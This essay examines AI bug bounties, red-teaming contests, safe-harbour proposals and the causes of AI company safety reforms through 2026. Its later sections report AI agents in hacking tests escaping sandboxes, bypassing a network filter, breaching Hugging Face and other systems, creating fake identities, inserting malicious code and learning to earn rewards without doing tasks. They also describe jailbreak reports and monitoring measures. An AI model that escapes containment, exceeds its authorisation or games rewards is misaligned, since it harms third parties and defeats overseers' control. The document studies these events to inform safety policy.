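These contests find talent that employers would miss. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. The top earner at DEF CON in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event, according to the Almanack. Companies gain testers who think differently from their engineers, and the testers gain access they could never get alone. The public Arena offers only models with safeguards, so anyone who wants to know what a model would do without them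 has to test privately. These private testers learn the most about a model's dangers, but they have promised not to disclose what they find.

Security hackers went through something similar in the 1990s, when some published flaws openly to force companies to act. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of one group, L0pht, to testify about weak security. They had something to tell the Senate partly because they had built their expertise in public. Singh and colleagues describe how many hackers later took jobs in the industry or became consultants.

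How much the public loses depends on who is recruited. In the stage model of co-optation, absorption matters because the people absorbed already had demands. The opposition loses little when a contest recruits a lawyer who enjoys puzzles and had never criticised an AI company. Contests select for skill, so they probably recruit many people with no demands, though some of them might have developed demands after seeing how easily the models failed.

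People can also take part and remain independent. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the 2024 DEF CON prize for best single submission and then wrote about it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. His employer did not depend on the developer, and the event's rules favoured publication. After Twitter dismissed her, Chowdhury moved to an organisation that tests companies' models from outside.

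Contест rankings offer an unusually good way to measure whether private work for AI companies makes testers less likely to criticize them publicly. If Gray Swan invites the top 50 performers to do private work, those ranked just below the cutoff should be about as skilled and as interested in AI safety as those just above it. Researchers could follow both groups for two years and compare what they publish about the sponsors and about other AI companies. If the invited testers published less about the sponsors but just as much about other companies, the contracts would be the likely reason. The groups would be small, and the researchers would still need to find out what the invited testers had persuaded the sponsors to change in private.

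## What testers and experts say in surveys, interviews and open letters

Testers can explain why they take part and how companies treat them, and experts can say which measures they expect to work. Their testimony helps in judging theories about motives, such as the safety-valve theory. It is weaker evidence about whether these programs replace safety reform, because no tester has seen what a company would have done without its bounty.

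### Where experts rank bounties

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take to reduce risk. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They said whether they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, then picked the ten they thought would work best together. The table gives the share of experts who agreed, for bounties and for three measures they rated more highly.

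| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Harm to democracy | CBRN risks | Bias and discrimination | In experts' top ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bug bounties | 57% | 41% | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Deeper access for vetted outside researchers | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% | 39% |
| Third-party audits before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |

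Most experts thought bounties would help with three of the four risks, but they rated most other measures higher. Bounties ranked between 15th and 24th, depending on the risk. Fewer than 2% of experts considered them technically infeasible, so doubts about feasibility don't explain the low ranking.

The experts rated audits and deeper access highly, and several wrote that outside scrutiny could catch risks that a company overlooks because of its own biases. An auditor examines a model before release, and a vetted researcher may see parts of it that the public can't, whereas a bounty usually offers neither pre-release review nor deeper access.

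The experts rated bounties best for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and worst for risks to democracy. They may have reasoned that a tester can show in one report that a model gives dangerous answers about a pathogen, while damage to an election may build up across millions of harmless-looking conversations, but this is only a guess.

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. The experts were therefore rating something very different from the voluntary bounties companies run. The assumption also rules out bounties pre-empting legislation, since the law already exists. A voluntary bounty would probably score lower, but so would a voluntary audit, and the survey can't show which score would fall more.

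Some experts themselves warned in written comments that bounties could create a false sense of security and should not replace mandated assessments. These few comments don't show how many of the other experts agreed.

A quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey. Four-fifths of respondents came from universities and nonprofits, and about 8% worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited. Some respondents might carry out the audits or receive the access that they rated highly. Probably few had run a bounty and knew what its reports led to.

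### What testers want from the work

The most detailed survey of bounty hunters covers ordinary software. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24. Hunters rated money and the chance to learn as the most important benefits. When choosing between programmes, they cared most about scope, meaning which systems and faults a company lets them test.

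Reputation ranked among the least important motives. In Gal-Or and colleagues' release-timing model, a company can offer smaller bounties when hunters value reputation more, so this result suggests that companies can't save much money that way. But people may be reluctant to admit that they work for status.

Bug hunters' biggest problem was communication, especially companies that didn't reply or that disputed their findings. Coser would have called this realistic conflict, because the hunters want a particular result from the company. But most of their complaints are about how companies handle individual reports, and a company can satisfy a hunter with a prompt reply and a fair payment without changing how it releases software.

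AI companies with more developed reporting policies more often promise to respond to reports of flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI companies receive such reports. Among companies whose published policies mentioned AI flaws, 65% made commitments about how they would respond, usually including a timetable, compared with 31% of those whose policies did not mention them. Piao and colleagues read only the policies, so they couldn't tell whether the companies kept these commitments.

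People who attack language models seem to have somewhat different motives. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed dozens of them for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2025), first released in 2023, before most AI bounties existed. The interviewees attacked models mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly because they worried about the harm the models could do.

This gives more reason to doubt that most testers have a grievance that testing programs could defuse, though those who worried about harm could still be co-opted. Bounties may have changed the mix of testers since then by attracting people who would not have done the work unpaid.

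In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues argued that testers can suffer psychologically when they play an abuser or an extremist to draw out harmful answers, and that employers should treat this as a workplace safety issue. The paper doesn't measure how many testers suffer. Its recommendation is hard to apply to bounties, because freelancers have no employer to provide counselling or limit their hours.

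Testers sometimes find that their reports change very little. Piao and colleagues describe how Boucher and colleagues, who are academics, told several companies that characters invisible to a reader could mislead their language models. They received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. This is good evidence that companies can fail to act on a serious report, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because researchers have more reason to write about a company that ignored them than about one that quietly fixed the problem.

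### The demand for a safe harbour

In March 2024 more than 100 researchers, journalists and lawyers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their systems without an invitation. An accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), explains that to find out whether a model will help a criminal, a researcher has to ask it for the kind of help a criminal would want. The company's terms forbid this, and its staff may suspend her account regardless of why she asked.

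The letter asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. It also asked them to let independent reviewers decide which researchers to protect from suspension, so that companies could not pick their own evaluators.

One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Reviewing applications would partly address this, but it would also slow research and exclude people without credentials. The lawyer who topped the rankings in Gray Swan's first Arena, for example, might have struggled to get approved.

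A year later, in a talk titled *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) described three things people did when they found a flaw in an AI model, all of which he considered poor outcomes. Some told nobody, because they didn't know where or how to report it. Some emailed one company, and others posted the flaw on social media so that nobody else could claim it first.

Longpre praised the companies' own testing teams, but pointed out that about a billion people used these systems. A company probably doesn't employ fluent speakers of all the languages those people speak, or enough doctors and lawyers to check the advice its model gives. He wanted outsiders to add to internal and contracted testing, not to replace either.

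*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and centres that would pass each report to every developer it concerns. It also recommends bug bounties for AI. Prominent advocates of uninvited testing therefore see bounties as part of the reform they want. They object to bounties that cover few kinds of harm and protect only people who accept the company's terms.

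In his talk, Longpre said that testers who found safety flaws had no legal protection and no real financial rewards, although OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer bounties. The rewards have since improved, most visibly when OpenAI opened its safety bounty to the public. Legal protection for people outside these programmes has been harder to get. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who test AI systems for bias and other harms, partly because it thought the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from the copyright law in question.

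### When one kind of testing has permission

Critics argue that an official channel can make all other testing look illegitimate. Once a company publishes rules for attacking its model, it can define responsible testers as those who follow them. A researcher who tests something out of scope or publishes without permission then looks like a troublemaker who refused a reasonable offer. The company can ban her with little harm to its reputation because it can point to the outsiders it welcomes.

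Some companies' rules do distinguish between testers who have permission and those who don't. Anthropic's usage policy forbids people to jailbreak its models for harmful answers without its authorisation. OpenAI's terms of late 2023 forbade users to bypass its safety measures. Under terms like these, a stranger can break the rules by sending a model the same message that a member of a private bounty is allowed to send.

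Companies have also used their terms against critics. In January 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus published images showing that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney had banned Southen's account and then others he opened to continue testing. A month later OpenAI answered a copyright lawsuit from the *New York Times* by accusing the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products with prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper replied that it had only used the products to look for evidence of copying.

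In both cases, the companies treated uninvited testing as misconduct, but neither company's argument depended on a bounty. OpenAI cited its terms of use, which it would have needed anyway to deal with ordinary abuse. Both disputes were also about copyright, where the companies had money at stake. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a bounty makes a company harsher towards outsiders.

Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, 67% of those that mentioned AI flaws had a safe-harbour clause to protect testers, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The AI rules may not have caused the extra protection, because companies with more developed policies tended to include more of everything. But the pattern doesn't support the idea that companies open an official channel and then withdraw protection from testers.

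About one in five of the 264 companies had a safe-harbour clause, though Piao and colleagues may have missed promises that companies made outside their reporting policies. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws at all, and 96 had no way to receive reports.

These clauses also protect testers only while they follow the company's rules, and the rules often exclude the flaws that worry safety critics. Companies accepted jailbreaks as eligible in only three of the policies' 11 references to them, and accepted harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Some companies accept reports of ineligible flaws through another channel but don't pay for them.

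The critics' argument holds up in a narrower form. Testers who use official channels seem to be better protected, while those outside them have roughly the same protection they already had under the terms of use. The gap between the two groups grows even if no company becomes harsher. A journalist or judge who compares them may then think worse of the outsider, but nobody can check this part of the argument by reading policies.

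Companies have been changing these rules quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to the AI parts of policies between 2018 and August 2025, more than half of which concerned what testers could report. The first change, made by Tripadvisor in 2018, excluded its AI product from its bounty. At least 20 companies made changes in 2024, and 13 of them explicitly accepted new kinds of AI flaws. Companies tended to address AI flaws later than academic researchers did, and after public incidents, so outside pressure may have contributed to these changes.

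### Sending one report to everyone affected

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a version of the reporting system the 2025 paper proposed. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or weren't sure which flaws belonged in them. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One had seven fields and another had 53, so a tester whose jailbreak worked on four companies' models might have to describe it in four different ways.

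People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first say whether it has already hurt anybody, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it shows them only the questions that fit their case, six of which they must answer.

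She can then download the finished report and deal with it herself, or send it to recipients she chooses, such as AI developers, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents. When she names a model, the system suggests its developer and other organisations that may need to know. It doesn't keep a central copy of her report, which reduces the risk that an attacker will steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

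Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. If a tester uses FLARE-AI to send a report to a government agency and a public database at the same time as the company, the company can no longer decide alone whether anyone else hears of the flaw. But a member of a confidential bounty who did this would probably break her agreement, so the system is more useful to people who have never signed one.

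Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have promised to connect their own systems to it. That is more than the open letter's signatories had in 2024, but a promise to receive reports commits a company to much less than a promise not to sue or ban the people who write them. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that safe-harbour protection "remain[s] essential".

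The FLARE-AI consultation provides little evidence about whether reports lead to reform. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and they pointed out confusing terms and missing options. The developers fixed many of these problems. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether people will report more flaws or companies will repair them faster.

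### Reasons to accept or refuse secrecy

A tester can defend accepting a confidential bounty on safety grounds, because criminals can use a published jailbreak before engineers have built a defence. Advocates of openness also take this risk seriously. Longpre and colleagues complained that people sometimes post jailbreaks irresponsibly on social media.

A tester may also get more of what bug hunters say they value from a private programme, which can offer good pay and a chance to learn from models the public can't access. If she mainly wants a flaw fixed, she may reasonably think a private conversation with an engineer will do more good than a post that embarrasses the company.

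A tester who refuses to promise secrecy can also cite safety. Longpre gave the example of a universal jailbreak that works on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A tester who has promised one of these companies to keep quiet can't warn the other three. If that company prefers not to help its competitors, only its own users are protected.

She may also have professional reasons. Academics and journalists build their careers on what they publish, so a finding that stays secret for years is worth little to them. Some will also think that a tester who needs a company's permission can't credibly judge its products, which is why the open letter wanted somebody other than the company to choose evaluators.

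Coordinated disclosure to every affected developer, not just one, could address much of both sides' concern about safety. The harder dispute is over secrecy that continues after a repair, which safety concerns do much less to justify.

Researchers will have trouble learning from surveys how private testers feel about this bargain. Some of the testers who know most about how companies respond to serious findings have promised not to discuss those findings, even with a researcher who offers anonymity. People who gave up after a company ignored their first report are unlikely to appear in a sample of active bounty hunters. Others could never take part, since 38% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws restricted who could enter, often by country. The consultation for FLARE-AI drew mainly on organisations in North America and Europe, although the flaws that companies' staff are most likely to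 miss may be in languages that few people in those regions speak.

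## What came before the safety reforms of 2023 to 2026

Most of the big safety changes at AI companies in 2026 followed internal tests or accidents during testing. Government evaluators made some of the findings, and in one case the US government acted after another company reported a fault. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic credited an open bounty or a contest when explaining the changes they made that August. Bounties have had more effect on public rules, because governments have asked AI companies to run them since 2023.

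### Why OpenAI paused

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and put them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

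One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It detected and contained the attack, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public therefore first heard of the failure from a victim that had never agreed to take part in a test.

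OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Later it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and because of early evidence from its own tests that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

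The dates help separate these causes. OpenAI stopped the research runs in July, before it reached its conclusion about Astra, so the break-in must explain that step. It started monitoring every use of Astra with tools after that conclusion, on 7 August. Either cause could have led to the two-week training pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent, according to Fortune (2026).

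OpenAI's test of Astra mattered because the company had committed in advance to act on such a result. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development of a model at the Critical level until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A decoupled procedure lacks this link between a finding and a release. But OpenAI also wrote the rule and decides when it applies, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic dropped a similar promise to pause in February 2026, Semafor reported at the time.

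Some of OpenAI's changes were meant to outlast the pause. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Because OpenAI accepted that much extra computing, this looks like a real reform of how it trains and tests models.

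It didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the September escape, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

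OpenAI's decisions thus came from accidents and internal tests, along with one crucial piece of information from Hugging Face. Outsiders could not have tested the research model or GPT-6.1 Astra under a public bounty, because OpenAI had released neither.

### Changes Anthropic made before and after its accidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation was running the tests, and a mistake in its setup had left the models with internet access.

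According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the end of August the company had paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a human.

Another finding behind these changes came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards than the public version, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributed most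 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's August findings are the clearest case in 2026 of a company acting on what permitted testing found, and AISI is a government body with special access. It could test Mythos 5 without the model's hacking safeguards and could publish its conclusions, whereas members of Anthropic's private bounties need permission to publish theirs. Anthropic has also said that work by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "materially improved the security of our systems", but it was thanking its partners, so the statement isn't a neutral assessment.

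Anthropic made several important changes before either set of incidents. In February 2026 it undid three days of training on an earlier Mythos model because monitoring showed that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It found problems in more than 10% of those environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

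According to Anthropic, internal monitoring and security concerns prompted this work, rather than a public scandal. That is evidence against the view that companies reform only after an accident. The accident then showed what the internal work had missed, which Anthropic said was evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

The accidents also complicate the relationship between testing and reform, because Claude did the damage during tests run by an outside organisation. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use a sealed sandbox, check it before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor the test as it runs. Much of the two companies' reform in August was therefore to testing itself. Safer tests reduce the danger of such accidents, but they don't change what a company must prove before it releases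 a model.

To find out why the models had behaved this way, Anthropic ran an experiment that no bounty hunter could have run. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments where cheating earned rewards. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models and the same model before the extra training misbehaved less. The result supports the company's decision to clean up its training environments, but it offers at most a partial explanation of the real incidents, and Anthropic called the link a hypothesis.

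### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the closest thing to a case in which a jailbreak report changed a release. In a bounty before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026 and had taken it offline by the night of 12 June.

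Amazon's researchers found their narrower jailbreak in those few days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter. They suggested he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed this sequence in *The week that changed AI* from interviews with people on several sides.

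The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act and then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

Amazon's report was the immediate trigger, but officials had other reasons to act. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called the administration. Officials were worried about Chinese access to Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cited. Anthropic had also spent months in a dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models. Amazon's report might have had much less effect if the administration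 had trusted Anthropic.

It is unclear whether this testing was permitted. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, sells access to its models and was among the first companies with access to an earlier Mythos model. Fortune could not establish whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Either way, Amazon's influence didn't come from a bounty, and very few testers can raise a finding with the Treasury secretary. A hacker also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Neither Anthropic nor the reporters who reconstructed the suspension gave that claim as a cause.

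The two sides mainly disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic considered it minor, while officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, rather than dismissing it as isolated.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic used its testing record to argue against the directive. It cited thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff. It said these tests had shown that the safeguards were stronger than any it had used before, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This is the clearest direct use of red teaming to oppose a restriction on a released model.

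In the same statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so it wasn't arguing against legislation. Its evidence was also compatible with Amazon's, since the testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak and Amazon had found a narrow one. The dispute was about whether a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing the model. A bounty that finds no jailbreak can't settle that question, because somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

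Many professional testers took Anthropic's side. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic also shared Amazon's report with the bounty pioneer Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. Many informed people thought a strict measure would make security worse, whereas defenders of bounties hope that testers will become informed advocates for reform. The critics of the measure may have been right, but they also wanted to use the model in their own work.

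The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after CAISI had reviewed the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. By itself, the new filter for Amazon's technique is little more than a fix for one fault. Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work alongside the evaluators. That could be a lasting change in how it releases models, although Anthropic made the promises voluntarily and described them as partly a continuation of existing work.

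Tighter safeguards can also hinder permitted testing. Anthropic intends Fable 5's filters to block bug bounty work, along with most other hacking, until it can restrict such uses to people it knows to be legitimate. Until then, someone who looks for flaws in ordinary software would have to use a different model.

### Faults that no bounty covered

The companies' published bounties did not cover the conduct behind that summer's break-ins. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of harmful actions by agents in its current products, but the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's bounties paid for jailbreaks, but a Claude model already running without its hacking safeguards did not need to be jailbroken.

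An ordinary software bug bounty might have come closest to preventing the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its agents got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a system for storing and sharing software. If an outsider had found the flaw first and Artifactory's maker had fixed it, the agents couldn't have escaped that way. But they might have found another way out, and the fix wouldn't have changed how OpenAI monitored its tests.

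Amazon's jailbreak was a different kind of fault because it worked on a model the public could use. Anthropic opened its bounty for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 only after the suspension. OpenAI and Anthropic could extend their bounties to unreleased models and test environments, but they would have to give outsiders the kind of access AISI has. This would be more like a contract with an evaluator than an open bounty.

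### From promises to laws about testing

Governments have treated permitted testing as part of reform since at least 2023. In July of that year, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised internal and external red teaming before release, and promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or to add AI to their existing bounties.

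The White House text said the commitments would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so bounties were formally a stopgap. They could still have pre-empted regulation by making it seem less urgent, but the next step was binding. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The change of president explains the revocation better than any belief that bounties had made the order unnecessary.

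The findings of the 2023 DEF CON event can't have led to either step, because the companies made their promises before the event and its organisers published their report months after Biden's order.

The European Union has gone furthest in writing permitted testing into its rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release. Under the same chapter, developers should give independent evaluators free access to their models.

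Developers that sign this chapter also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A company's disclosure policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are much closer to what safe-harbour campaigners want than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's private bounties. But they protect evaluators who meet a company's published criteria, so a stranger who jailbreaks a model without asking may not be covered.

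California took longer to pass a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He did not cite bounties or red teaming as a reason. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In a 2025 report, they recommended legal protection for good-faith outside testers, similar to what security researchers have.

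The law that followed, SB 53, left this protection out. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, describe how they use outside evaluators, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. Members of the public, including testers, can report incidents to the state through a route that no company controls, but the law defines critical incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, so most jailbreaks wouldn't qualify. Legislators gave employees stronger rights than testers, even though testers and their allies had influenced the advice.

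New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds mandatory audits, the kind of outside check that experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey rated well above bounties.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has said it will join. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill is only a proposal, but it shows that legislators responded to an accident within weeks.

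In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord has no legal force. If the breadth effect from the experiments on voluntary programmes applies here, a joint promise by several leading companies is more likely to weaken demand for a law than any single company's bounty. It is too early to tell whether that is happening.

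### The triggers side by side

In the table, "outside testing" means permitted testing, so it leaves out a company's own tests.

| Change | What came before it | Did outside testing supply the finding? | Role of bounties or red teaming in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Concern about fast-improving AI models | No single finding known | Companies promised both |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | New duties in the AI Act | No single finding known | The code recommends bounties and outside evaluation |
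| California's SB 53, 2025 | The veto of SB 1047 and an expert report | No single finding known | Experts urged protection for outside testers |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Concern about severe harm from AI | No single finding known | Not established |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not established | Not established | The bill makes audits mandatory |
| Anthropic's freeze on training changes, April 2026 | Problems that its own monitoring found | No | None given |
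| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's report, on top of officials' earlier worries | Unclear, because Amazon's permission is unclear | Anthropic cited red teaming against the suspension |
| OpenAI's pauses, July and August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's tests of Astra | No | OpenAI red-teamed its research systems during the pause |
| Anthropic's measures, August 2026 | Accidents in outside tests, AISI's report and OpenAI's disclosure | Partly | Anthropic set stricter rules for outside evaluators |
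| OpenAI's pause and shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Agents' escapes and internal tests | No | None reported |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A summer of AI incidents and calls for restraint | Not established | The accord relies on auditors |

There are so few cases that one new disclosure could change the overall pattern. Most of the company changes were made by two companies, which published unusually detailed accounts. Anthropic, for example, lists evaluations by AISI, CAISI and the research organisation METR among its voluntary commitments. A company that tests and publishes less would appear to have had fewer incidents. The two companies also chose how to describe their own motives, and both had reasons to present a pause as prudence.

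Dramatic causes are easier to identify than gradual ones. A break-in has a date, a victim and a police report. If engineers slowly changed how they train a model in response to hundreds of bounty submissions, nobody outside the company could trace the decision to any one of them. Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers after a public contest may be an example of this gradual influence. The table therefore gives better evidence about what causes sudden pauses than about what improves models over several years.

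It also can't show how often people use bounties to argue against a law. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 and Newsom's veto message are only two documents, and companies make many of their arguments in private meetings. Researchers could measure this by collecting companies' letters on bills such as SB 1047 and SB 53 and counting how often the letters mention red teaming or bounties to support or oppose a bill.

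Reforms that never happened are even harder to find, but OpenAI's record contains something close to one. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were using Artifactory to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised the same system and caused an outage, according to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some of these warning signs and failed to act on others. In May, OpenAI needed somebody with the authority to stop the tests until engineers understood what the agents were doing, rather than a bounty hunter to discover the problem.
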